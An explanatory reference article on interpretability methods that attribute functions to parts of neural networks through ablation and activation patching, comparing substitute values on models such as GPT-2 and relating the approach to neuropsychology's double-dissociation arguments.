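# Attributing Functions to Modules in AI Systems by Ablation and Intervention

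## What does it mean to say that a module performs a function?

Many AI systems consist of several connected parts. A voice assistant may combine one network that processes sound with another that produces text, and each network contains thousands of smaller parts whose behaviour comes from training rather than an engineer's plan. To find out what a part does, researchers remove it, replace it or alter its output, and observe how the system's behaviour changes. Neuroscientists have long inferred the function of a brain region in the same way, from what an animal or a patient can no longer do after losing it.

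The effects of damaging a part are less direct evidence of its function than they seem. A trained network often spreads one piece of information over many parts, and a single part often contributes to many tasks, so it remains an open question how far functions can be located in particular parts. People can also mean quite different things when they say that a part has a "function" or "does" something.

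### A spoken question and its path through the system

Suppose someone asks a phone "What is the capital of Austria?" and the screen shows "Vienna". The phone runs a speech language model, which is a language model that receives encoded audio. (In the cascade design, a recogniser transcribes the audio and the language model receives only the transcript.) The recording passes through three networks.

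The speech encoder first turns the sound into a long list of vectors (ordered lists of numbers), each describing a short stretch of the recording and some of its surroundings. There are usually too many vectors for the language model to use, and they have the wrong format, so a small trained network, the adapter, shortens the list and converts each vector into the form that the language model accepts. The language model then processes the converted vectors, along with any written instructions, and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next, with "Vienna" the most probable.

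The encoder and the language model both consist of layers, processing stages stacked one on another. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, a layer contains attention heads and neurons. An attention head moves information between positions in the sequence. It computes how relevant other positions are to the current one and mixes in information from them in that proportion. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and produces one number from it. An activation is the value that a neuron, a head or a whole layer produces on a particular input. Activations therefore change with every question, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

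Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, describe the transformer as a set of parallel streams, one for each position in the input. Each layer reads information from the streams and adds its result back. This makes it practical to experiment on single parts, because if someone disables one attention head, the streams continue past it and the system still produces an answer, good or bad.

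### Containing, affecting and computing

Suppose an engineer says that the encoder's tenth layer "handles" country names. She might mean that the layer's activations contain information about the country, that the layer affects the answer, or that it computes which country the speaker named. Each claim can be true while the next is false.

To test whether activations contain some information, researchers train a probe, a separate small classifier that predicts a property from the activations alone. A probe on the encoder's output might well tell whether the speaker is a child or an adult. But the capital of Austria is the same for both, and if the rest of the system doesn't use the speaker's age, removing that information wouldn't change the answer. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody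 would conclude that the pond represents the word.

To show that a part affects the output, someone has to interfere with it. Disabling the adapter in the phone makes the system fail on the Austria question, as it does on every other spoken question. This shows that the adapter matters, but not that it recognises countries, let alone capitals, since it may only be changing the format of what passes through. A part can even matter without carrying any information about the input. If a neuron's activation is 5 on every recording, a probe can learn nothing about the input from it, but the later layers were trained with that value present, so setting it to zero could disrupt them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) sets the outputs of parts of language models to zero to test how necessary and how specific those parts are, and notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value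 for a model.

The claim that a part computes a particular thing is the most demanding kind, because it has to specify the input, the output and how they are related. A well-studied case is the induction head, a kind of attention head that continues repeated patterns. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", the head matches the second "cat" to the earlier one, attends to the word that followed it, and raises the probability of "sat". This description is useful because it makes specific predictions that could prove wrong in many ways, including where the head will attend and what will happen on a new sequence. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says a description of a part's role should cover what activates it or what follows from its activation, preferably both, and treats any such description as a candidate until someone has validated it.

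*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) gives an example of good evidence, from a transformer that plays Sudoku. The researchers collected 1,000 board positions that each had two cells open to only one digit. They then took the neuron or neurons they had linked to the cell the model was about to fill, and replaced the activation with its average. The probability of the right digit in that cell fell by 0.59, and its logit (the raw score behind the probability) fell by 11.4. The logit for the other cell on the same board rose by 0.66, so the intervention impaired one placement without impairing the other. Activations in the middle layers already ranked the correct digit first, however, so the late neuron only made the model select that digit and did not work it out.

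A plain ablation seldom establishes what function a part performs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains why in formal terms. An ablation experiment corresponds to a very small causal model with an input, an output and one two-valued variable, which treats the part as a switch. The experiment can show that the part matters, but not what passes through it when it is intact. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) similarly distinguishes ablation, which measures how important a part is, from patching, which traces causal relations between parts.

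Activation patching means replacing a part's output on one input with its output on another. In the phone, a researcher could record a head's activation while the system processes "What is the capital of Australia?", then insert it while the system processes the same question about Austria. If the answer changes to "Canberra", the head has carried the identity of the country, and the patch has changed the answer in the way that hypothesis predicts rather than just disrupting it.

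Philosophers usually require something further before they speak of representation. On the account that Millière and Buckner adopt, an activation pattern represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can misrepresent. An example of such misrepresentation is when a speaker mumbles "Austria", the encoder produces the pattern that normally goes with "Australia", and the phone replies "Canberra". We can sensibly call that pattern mistaken only if it stands for a country.

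### Parts, places and functions

Here, a module is a part of a system with identifiable inputs and outputs. It can be a component that a designer built in, such as the encoder, or a group of neurons that an analyst picked out afterwards. The right way to divide a trained network into modules is unsettled. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes a move towards more abstract or more distributed units, because the obvious ones do not always match a model's internal logic.

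Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, define modularity as a correspondence between strongly interconnected components and the functions they perform. That packs two properties into one word, and it helps to keep them apart:

- *Structural modularity* is the division of a system into parts with dense connections inside and sparse connections to one another. The phone has it by construction, since everything the encoder passes on goes through the adapter.
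- *Functional specialisation* is the degree to which a part contributes to one task or operation and not to others.

A network's wiring diagram can show whether it is divided into modules, but not whether each module has a specialised function. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite work in which ordinary networks developed clusters of neurons without being designed to, and other work in which a sub-network that had learned one sub-task was not reused for similar ones. Specialisation also comes in degrees. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a current language model, ablating neurons from a task's own domain reduced accuracy more than ablating neurons from other domains.

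Localisation is the claim that a given part carries out a given function. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) separates it from two easier questions: whether a part responds selectively to certain inputs, and whether damage to the part harms one function while sparing others. Answers to these questions often serve as evidence for localisation, but a later section shows the many ways this inference can fail, even when there is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms only task X and damage to another harms only task Y.

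An intervention changes an internal value of a running system from what it would otherwise have been. An ablation is an intervention meant to remove a part's contribution. Millière and Buckner follow the philosopher James Woodward in defining causation through interventions. On this definition, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else stays fixed. The definition suits neural networks unusually well, because a researcher can hold everything else fixed and repeat the same run many times.

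Ablations also provide evidence about whether a part is necessary or sufficient for a task. A part is necessary if the task fails without it, and sufficient if the task succeeds with it when the other candidate parts are disabled. A part can easily have one property without the other. Suppose two heads in the language model both pass on the name of the country, and either one alone is enough for the task. Then each head is sufficient among the candidates, but neither is necessary. A researcher who removes them one at a time will find no effect and may conclude that neither contributes to the task.

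The last term causes the most trouble. In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units carries the information, and each unit also takes part in other patterns. Take a toy code with three neurons:

| Country | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Australia | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hungary | 0 | 1 | 1 |

No neuron in this table represents Austria alone. If someone sets neuron 1 to zero, the pattern for Austria becomes 0, 1, 0, which is as close to Hungary's pattern as to Austria's original one. Australia's pattern is damaged in the same way, while Hungary's doesn't change. An experimenter who tested only Austria and Hungary would see a selective loss and might wrongly conclude that neuron 1 is where the network stores Austria. Real networks have far more units and far more overlap, and Millière and Buckner conclude that the effects of local damage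 become correspondingly hard to interpret.

### The ablation effect

Researchers put a number on all this by comparing the damaged system with the intact one:

**ablation effect = performance with the part ablated − performance intact**

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, define the effect of an ablation formally. Let M(x) be the system's output on input x, and let M_A(x, a) be its output when we set the value of part A to a and leave the rest of the system unchanged. With a score m for outputs and a set of inputs D, the effect is the average over D of m(M_A(x, a)) minus the average of m(M(x)). If m measures accuracy, a negative effect means that the ablation reduced accuracy. For a total ablation, a must also be independent of x, so that A passes on no information about the input, but how to choose a is a separate question.

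The effect of ablating a part depends on the task, the inputs and the measure. Suppose the phone answers 900 of 1,000 spoken questions about capitals correctly, but only 600 with one head ablated. Ablating the head lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points. It could have no effect when the same questions are typed. The choice of measure can matter as much. Li and Janson measure how closely the ablated model's predictions match the intact model's, rather than whether they are correct. If a head wrongly pushes the answer towards "Canberra", ablating it raises accuracy but lowers agreement with the intact model, so the head looks harmful by the first measure and important by the second.

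The same component can appear to help or hinder a network depending on which score is used, as Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) found in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*. They studied networks that find objects in photographs, draw a box round each and name it. They set random portions of a trained network's weights to zero, using 100 random selections at each level of damage, and scored the boxes and the names separately. In a model called DETR, they damaged the decoder's cross-attention, the component that draws on the encoded image. When they zeroed half of its weights throughout the network, the heaviest level of damage, the box score fell by 26 points. The naming score had held steady at all lower levels. When they zeroed 30 per cent of the component's weights in a single block of layers, the naming score rose slightly whichever block they chose, by at most 1.3 points.

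"Ablation study" also commonly means retraining a model without some component, which engineers often do when they publish a new model to show that the component is useful. *AutoAblation* (Sheikholeslami, Meister and colleagues, 2021) defines a trial on a model as training and evaluating it with one or more components left out. This tests whether a network can learn to manage without the component, whereas ablating a trained network tests whether that network relies on it. The results can differ greatly. DETR's designers removed every encoder block before training and lost 3.9 points of average precision. Hütten and colleagues zeroed half the weights of the encoder's self-attention after training and lost 39 points on boxes and 29 on names. The scores are different measures, so the losses can't be compared directly, but a network trained without an encoder has had all of training to learn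 to compensate. The rest of this reference uses "ablation" for changes to a trained system.

### Where the term comes from

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, introduced the word "ablation" to the field in a tutorial on speech understanding systems that he gave in 1974 and published in 1975. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) notes that he took it from biology. According to Hütten and colleagues, he introduced it because people often do not know how much each part of a system contributes, even when they have engineered the system deliberately.

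The systems of the time gave him good reason to think so. *The Hearsay Speech Understanding System* (Reddy, Erman and colleagues, 1973) presented an early one from Carnegie Mellon University. Its separate "knowledge sources" dealt with sounds, grammar and meaning, and communicated through a shared store of data called a blackboard. In a chess task, the module for meaning used the position on the board to reject partial sentences that made no sense. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy writes that researchers could remove knowledge sources from its successor, Hearsay-II, to test how effective they were. He also warns that a designer faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, and that the choices interacted, so nobody could judge one outside the total system.

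Removing a component is informative only if the system still partly works afterward, because a system that has stopped working altogether gives the same result whichever component engineers removed. Ablating the phone's entire encoder therefore teaches them very little. Neural networks often keep working when smaller parts are removed. Early researchers who disabled units at random found that performance tended to decline gradually, a property known as graceful degradation.

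Hearsay-II was easier to experiment on than a neural network in one respect, because removing a knowledge source just left fewer entries on the blackboard. A layer in a neural network takes a number from every unit that feeds it, so whoever ablates a unit has to choose a number to replace its output.

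## What should take the place of a removed module?

Suppose an engineer deletes the adapter in the phone to find out what it contributes. The encoder produces vectors of, say, 1,280 numbers, but the language model only accepts vectors of 4,096. Without the adapter the sizes don't match, and the program stops with an error. To get an answer, she has to supply vectors of 4,096 numbers in place of the adapter's output. They could be all zeros, the adapter's average output, or its output on another recording, and each choice makes a different experiment.

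Attention heads look easier to delete because a head only adds its output to the stream, which continues without it, but deleting one still changes the sum that later layers learned to use. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, use this additive structure to shrink language models. They point out that setting a head's output to zero is equivalent to removing the head, and setting it to its average is equivalent to replacing the head with a fixed vector. Oskin (2026) observes in *Through the Looking Glass* that a transformer has no null value for a part's output, so every ablation substitutes some value.

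### The usual substitutes

Let A(x) be the part's normal output on input x, and let M_A(x, a), as before, be the system's output when a takes its place. The methods differ only in how they choose a:

| Method | Substitute a | Depends on the current input? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | No |
| Mean ablation | E[A(X′)], the average over a reference set of inputs | No |
| Resample ablation | A(X′), for an input X′ drawn at random | No |
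| Counterfactual ablation | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a partner chosen for x | Yes |
| Optimal ablation | a*, the constant that minimises E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))] | No |
| Added noise | A(x) + ε, where ε is random | Yes |

Here E stands for an average, and the loss L measures how far the altered system's output is from the intact system's.

Take a neuron whose activation is 4 for Austria, 5 for Hungary and 6 for Australia, and suppose someone asks about Austria. Zero ablation inserts a value that the later layers have never received. Mean ablation inserts 5, if the three countries are equally common, and 5 happens to be the value for Hungary. Resampling inserts 4, 5 or 6 at random. Counterfactual ablation, with the same question about Australia as the partner, inserts 6. Noise might turn the 4 into 4.3, which still points towards Austria, so it weakens the information by a degree that depends on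 the dose. Optimal ablation inserts whichever number keeps the system's answers closest, on average over all the questions, to the ones it would have given anyway. (All six methods act on the part's whole output, unlike concept erasure, which removes only the directions that predict one chosen property.)

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) shows why zero and mean ablation can give different results. A part's output is the sum of its average μ and a deviation δ(x) that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both, whereas mean ablation removes only δ(x). If a neuron's activation is always 5, δ(x) is always zero, so mean ablation changes nothing, even if zero ablation does a lot of harm.

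### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a substitute can harm performance. *Deletion* removes the information that A(x) carried about the input. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information. The substitute may lead the later layers to treat x as a different input, or it may contradict what the remaining parts supply, giving the later layers a combination that never occurred in training. Someone who ablates a part to find out how important it is usually wants to measure only deletion.

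Their example can be adapted to the phone by supposing that it receives only questions about Austria and Australia, equally often, and that one part carries all the information distinguishing them. If that information is removed and the rest of the system adjusts sensibly, the phone gives "Vienna" and "Canberra" a probability of one half each. With the standard logarithmic loss, the penalty is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the part's output for Australia while the phone processes the question about Austria, the phone answers "Canberra" with certainty and the penalty is infinite. The phone loses the same information in both cases, so the difference in penalty comes entirely from spoofing.

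Mean ablation can also spoof, as with the value of 5 for Hungary, because an average of meaningful values can itself be meaningful.

### Why the optimal constant gives the smallest loss

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation and prove that it never gives a larger loss than any other method whose substitute is independent of the input. Those methods include zero, mean and resample ablation.

For a fixed value a, let g(a) = E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))] be the average loss when a replaces the part's output on every input. By definition, a* minimises g, so g(a*) ≤ g(a) for every a.

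If a method draws its substitute S independently of the input X, knowing that S = a does not change which inputs are likely, so the average loss over the cases where S = a is g(a). The method's overall loss is therefore E[g(S)], which is at least g(a*) because g is never lower than g(a*). This includes methods that use a constant such as zero, where S never varies.

The argument fails for substitutes that depend on the input. The extreme case is A(x) itself, which gives no loss because it changes nothing.

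All the independent methods delete all of the part's information about the input. If one of them gives a larger loss than a* does, deletion cannot explain the excess, and Li and Janson attribute it to spoofing. Some of the loss under a* may also come from spoofing, because a part that normally sends strong, exact signals may have no value that conveys uncertainty to the later layers. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, a series of small steps that each aim to lower the loss. This gives a good constant, but not one guaranteed to be the best.

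### A test on GPT-2 small

To see how much this matters in practice, they used a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had made a standard test case in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model is GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. One can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 heads, including backup heads that copy the name only when the usual heads are disabled.

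Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and suspected that later layers rely on a part's average output as a built-in constant. They instead replaced each part's output with its mean over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". In the task's own sentences one name always occurs twice, so a mean over those would have preserved that fact, which the model needs for the task. They also averaged within each template to preserve grammatical information. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the inputs being averaged, so its results are hard to interpret unless the researchers say which inputs they used.

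Li and Janson ablated each of the model's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks (the layers' groups of neurons) one at a time. For counterfactual ablation, they paired each sentence with a copy that had random, distinct names. "Counterfactual mean" in the table below is the average over such copies. The middle column gives the median, over all heads and blocks, of the optimal-ablation loss divided by the loss under each method. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of the heads and blocks matches the counterfactual ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

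| Substitute | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median part, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation comes from giving the rest of the model misleading input, not from removing information. For mean ablation, the share is still about two-thirds. The last column is weaker evidence because nobody knows the true importance of each head in GPT-2, so agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is right. Li and Janson chose counterfactual ablation as the standard of comparison because, of the older methods, it changes the least apart from the names.

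### Older rankings made with zeros

Since at least 2019, researchers have zeroed parts of language models to see which ones matter. On this task, ranking parts by the effect of zeroing them gives a result that only loosely resembles the counterfactual ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.590. A head can rank near the top because zero is a strange value for it, whatever information it carries. Anyone who relies on an old zero-based ranking of GPT-2's parts to say where the model handles some piece of information should rerun the experiment with another substitute.

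GPT-2 may be an unusually bad case, though. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested a range of grammatical phenomena in seven language models. For each phenomenon, it ablated the 1% of units most closely linked to it, once with zeros and once with an average activation. The performance drops from the two substitutes correlated at 0.988 or higher in five of the models, but at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models, the average activations were so close to zero that the two substitutes were nearly the same, while in GPT-2 the averages were often far from zero.

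Other recent models give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B that mattered for school mathematics problems. The score on those problems fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference well within the variation between samples of questions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared zeros and means in five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For groups of heads and feed-forward blocks, the drops in accuracy with zeros and with means correlated at 0.97. For groups of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how the researchers picked the neurons. In two Llama models, one set of neuron groups looked clearly less necessary with means than with zeros.

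So a large effect from removing a group of parts in a recent model probably doesn't depend on using zeros as the replacement. These comparisons are much weaker evidence about how to rank single parts with similar effects. Zeros and means can also give similar results because both distort the model's later computation in the same way.

Mean ablation is gentler than zero ablation, but it is not always more informative. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean ablation of a set of heads linked to reasoning lowered performance from about 60 to about 50, and so did mean ablation of a comparison set. The researchers kept zero ablation for their main results and claimed only that those results showed what the model needs under complete removal.

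### Keeping a few parts and replacing the rest

The substitute matters even more in tests of sufficiency, where a researcher keeps a few parts and replaces everything else. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 small's design and, for each prediction, identified the small set of components that contributed most to the predicted word. Replacing that set with zeros changed the prediction in 81% of cases, compared with 74% for means and 75% for resampled values. When he instead kept the set and replaced all the other components, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, but only 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

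Zeroing everything outside the set makes the set look better than it is, for a reason unrelated to how the set works. Most of what this model adds at any position lowers the score of the word it finally predicts. Zeroing removes those contributions, so the predicted word can even score higher than in the intact model.

Li and Janson found that the choice of substitute can also change how good a circuit appears, where a circuit is a set of parts and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. They compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand with circuits from an automated search. When means, resampled values or counterfactual outputs replaced everything outside the circuit, the search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85% less loss than the hand-made one. With optimal constants, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Much of the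 hand-made circuit's apparent failure therefore came from the substitute values.

### The case for counterfactual pairs, and its limits

A good counterfactual partner differs from the original input in only one fact. For the phone, it could be the same speaker asking the same question about another country. If a researcher instead takes a head's output from a recording of "Who wrote Hamlet?", the topic, the sentence structure and perhaps the voice change along with the country, and the later layers must combine that output with outputs from other parts that still reflect the original question. Li and Janson's results show that these extra differences matter. Resampling did relatively little damage in a task about years, where every prompt had the same wording apart from the subject and the dates. It did much more in the indirect-object task, where the templates differ and the words of one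 sentence rarely line up with those of another.

The choice of partner also determines what the experiment tests. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, makes this point with the indirect-object task. If a random name replaces one of the original names in the partner sentence, the experiment tests how the model prefers the right name to a random one, not how it comes to produce a name at all.

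On that benchmark, one search method found much better circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 when it used counterfactual outputs. It scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 for means and 0.30 for optimal constants, where lower is better. But the benchmark also used counterfactual outputs to grade the circuits, which gave that version of the search an advantage. A fairer check used a model trained to contain a known circuit. There the same search did slightly worse with counterfactual outputs, scoring 0.73 against 0.78 for means and 0.77 for optimal constants, where 1 is perfect. In a related result, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports that gradient-based methods that rank parts well under counterfactual replacement did much worse when parts were replaced with zeros.

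Suitable partners can be hard to find. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and the same phrase with "not" added. The extra word shifts every later word by one position, so a researcher who copies outputs position by position puts the output for "a" where the output for "city" belongs. Speech would make this worse, since "Australia" takes longer to say than "Austria" and the timing would vary even between careful recordings by one speaker.

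A partner's output also depends on the original input, so it may leave useful information in place. If the partner of the question about Austria is one about Hungary, the substitute still conveys that the country is in central Europe. A substitute can also add misleading information. A patch from Australia pushes the phone towards "Canberra", which is useful for testing *what* a head carries but inflates the estimate of how much worse the phone performs without the head.

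### When a substitute opens an unused route

A substitute can also change the answer in the expected way for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions routinely produce activations that the network never produces naturally. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, and its natural outputs fill a disc of radius r. If an intervention combines the first number from the disc's rightmost point with the second number from its top point, the result lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, even though each number occurs in natural outputs. This departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, but Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a route through the network that ordinary inputs never use.

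An activation's distance from natural ones is a poor guide to which of these has happened. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every test sentence, and ran about 1.4 million interventions. By switching the pathways off, they could tell which successful interventions depended on them. In a task about "he" and "she", two common measures of distance did worse than chance at identifying those interventions. Interventions optimised by an algorithm to produce a particular answer were especially likely to depend on the planted pathways. When the pathways were of the kinds that push neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of the successful optimised interventions on this task worked mainly through them.

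Optimal ablation also uses optimisation, in this case to keep the model's answers as close to unchanged as possible. The optimisation could in principle find a dormant pathway that does the ablated part's work, which would make the part look less important than it is. Li and Janson acknowledge this risk but doubt that models have many such pathways, since they would waste capacity. Liu and Chen did not test optimal ablation, but their results for unmodified models mostly fit this view. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of one optimised method's successes on a subject-verb agreement task relied on such neurons. Their check also cannot reliably detect a pathway in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is abnormal.

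### Ablating a trained system or retraining it

If a network has no neutral value, engineers can train one into it with dropout, which sets random units to zero throughout training so that the network learns to treat a zero as missing information. Zero ablation then measures the effect of deletion quite accurately. But, as Li and Janson explain, training with dropout produces a different network. It leads the network to spread its computation over many parts so that it can still work when some are lost, which makes each part look less important and any function harder to locate.

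The same difficulty affects every study that retrains a system without some part, since retraining shows what a designer could leave out, not what the original system uses. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) both ablated one component, layer normalisation, and trained networks to work without it. Layer normalisation divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation. Baroni and colleagues replaced that standard deviation with a fixed average, which amounts to mean ablation. Doing this everywhere at once broke GPT-2 irreparably.

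They then replaced the normalisation blocks one at a time, training the model further after each replacement. The largest model, GPT-2 XL, ended with a prediction loss of 2.505 on held-out text, compared with 2.480 for a copy that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation. More training did not close such gaps, so normalisation seems to bring a small lasting benefit. However, a network can predict text nearly as well without it.

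Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. That is fair for the task, but it doesn't follow for the original GPT-2, which stopped working when all its normalisation was removed at once. The retrained models also worked differently inside, with certain neurons that adjust the original model's confidence now inactive. The retrained GPT-2 XL was so overconfident on a handful of unusual sequences that its average loss on one large text collection rose from 2.4 to 130.

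An engineer might likewise build a new phone without a separate adapter by training the language model to accept the encoder's vectors directly. If the new phone answered as well as the old one, she would have good reason to drop the adapter from the design, but she would still not know what the adapter did in the old phone.

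## What follows when removing one part harms one task?

Suppose an engineer ablates one attention head in the phone, with a carefully chosen substitute. The phone now gets most questions about capital cities wrong, but it does arithmetic as well as before. She concludes that the head looks up capitals. Written out, the inference is:

1. With the head ablated, the phone fails on capitals but not on arithmetic.
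2. So the intact phone relies on the head to answer questions about capitals.
3. So questions about capitals need something from the head that arithmetic doesn't need.
4. So the head's function is to look up capitals.

Only the first line is an observation. To infer that the intact phone relies on the head, she has to assume that the phone fails because it lacks what the head supplied, not because the ablation disrupted the remaining parts. To infer that arithmetic doesn't need the head, she has to assume that removing the head would have harmed arithmetic if arithmetic needed it. Even if both assumptions are right, the phone may have no operation for "looking up capitals", which is only her name for one set of test questions.

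### The howling radio

Removing a part from a radio may make it howl, but that doesn't mean the part's function was to suppress howling. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, the British psychologist Richard Gregory uses this example against neurologists who see a new symptom after brain damage and infer that the lost region used to prevent it. He says he made the argument in his first paper, at an early meeting on what became artificial intelligence.

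His explanation is that removing a part leaves a different system, in which the remaining parts still work but behave differently because their internal environment has changed. For example, the missing part might be a capacitor that steadies the radio's supply voltage. Without it, some of the amplifier's output can leak back to its input through the power supply, and the amplifier produces a howl by boosting that signal again and again. The argument also applies to lost abilities, because the howling radio no longer plays music, even though the capacitor wasn't what played it.

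Gregory accepted that vision and memory have their own regions of the brain, "very, very broadly", but objected to working out what each piece does by removing it. In the phone, a good substitute for the head reduces the problem but can't eliminate it, because the later layers still don't receive their normal input.

### Why two opposite deficits count for more

Another weakness of a single deficit is that the unharmed task may also use the removed part but need less of it. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of someone with a damaged knee who walks normally but can't run, though both use the knee. The phone's arithmetic might likewise use the ablated head and survive because the sums were easy.

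Researchers therefore look for a second case with the opposite pattern. The two cases together form a double dissociation. *Functional localization and double dissociations* (Medler, Dawson and Kingstone, 2005) cites the classic pair. Paul Broca's patients, with damage towards the back of the left frontal lobe, understood speech fairly well but could not speak. Carl Wernicke's patients, with damage in the temporal lobe, could speak but understood little.

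Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes a more exact pair of cases from research on reading. One patient could read every regular word and every made-up word, but only 47% of irregular words. Another could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many psychologists concluded that readers have one module that looks up whole words and another that applies spelling rules.

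Opposite deficits in two patients can rule out an explanation that a single deficit cannot. Suppose both tasks draw on one resource, such as the working neurons in a single module, and neither score rises as the resource shrinks. Let f(r) and g(r) be the scores when an amount r of the resource remains. If patient A has at least as much left as patient B, then f(r_A) ≥ f(r_B) and g(r_A) ≥ g(r_B), so A does at least as well as B on both tasks. A single resource of this kind therefore cannot explain the scores if A beats B on one task and B beats A on the other.

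Many apparent double dissociations don't pass this test. Suppose A scores 70 on one task and 90 on another, while B scores 40 and 10. Their deficits look opposite because A does worse on the first task and B does worse on the second. But A outscores B on both tasks, so B may just have more of the same damage. Bullinaria calls this a resource artefact and notes that it is rather easy to produce in neural networks. The two reading patients pass the test because each clearly outscores the other on one kind of word.

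In the phone example, the engineer would need another head whose ablation ruins arithmetic but leaves capitals intact. That would rule out the explanation that capitals are simply harder. Gregory's objection would still apply to both ablations.

### A network in which undamaged parts fail

In *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, the neuropsychologist Martha Farah (1994) gave the name "locality assumption" to the premise Gregory had attacked, that undamaged components go on functioning as they did before the damage. The assumption follows from a view of the mind as a set of modules with little access to one another's information. Farah argued that it is probably false in general, citing three disorders: loss of knowledge about living things, trouble disengaging visual attention, and loss of overt face recognition.

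The network for living things came from her earlier work with James McClelland. *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment* (Farah and McClelland, 1991) began with patients who had more trouble identifying living things than nonliving things. One identified 90% of pictures of nonliving things but only 6% of living ones. Other patients had the opposite problem, including one who matched spoken words to pictures correctly 86% of the time for animals and 67% for objects.

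Elizabeth Warrington and her colleagues had suggested that the brain separates knowledge of how things look from knowledge of what they do or are for, rather than storing knowledge of living and nonliving things in different places, as the obvious reading has it. People tell a leopard from similar animals mainly by its appearance, and a desk from other furniture mainly by its use. To measure this difference, Farah and McClelland had 42 students underline descriptions in dictionary definitions, with half marking words about appearance and half marking words about function. Visual descriptions outnumbered functional ones by 7.7 to 1 for living things, but only by 1.4 to 1 for nonliving things.

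They then built a network with 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meaning, of which 60 were visual and 20 functional. The network learned ten living and ten nonliving things, each represented by a random pattern of activation. On average, a living thing used 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and a nonliving thing used 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units. Connections ran in both directions, so activation circulated among the units for ten cycles before the experimenters read the answer. The network had to produce the right name for a picture, or the right picture for a name, out of 20 possibilities.

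Farah and McClelland destroyed random units in one of the two pools and measured the share of correct answers:

| Units destroyed | Nonliving things | Living things |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% of visual | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 99% of visual | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 60% of functional | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 99% of functional | 0.73 | 1.00 |

This is a double dissociation, even by the strict test. The network that lost 60% of its visual units did worse on living things and better on nonliving things than the network that lost 99% of its functional units. Yet no pool of units is dedicated to living things. The visual units carry information about how everything looks, and losing them harms performance on living things most because most of the network's information about living things is visual.

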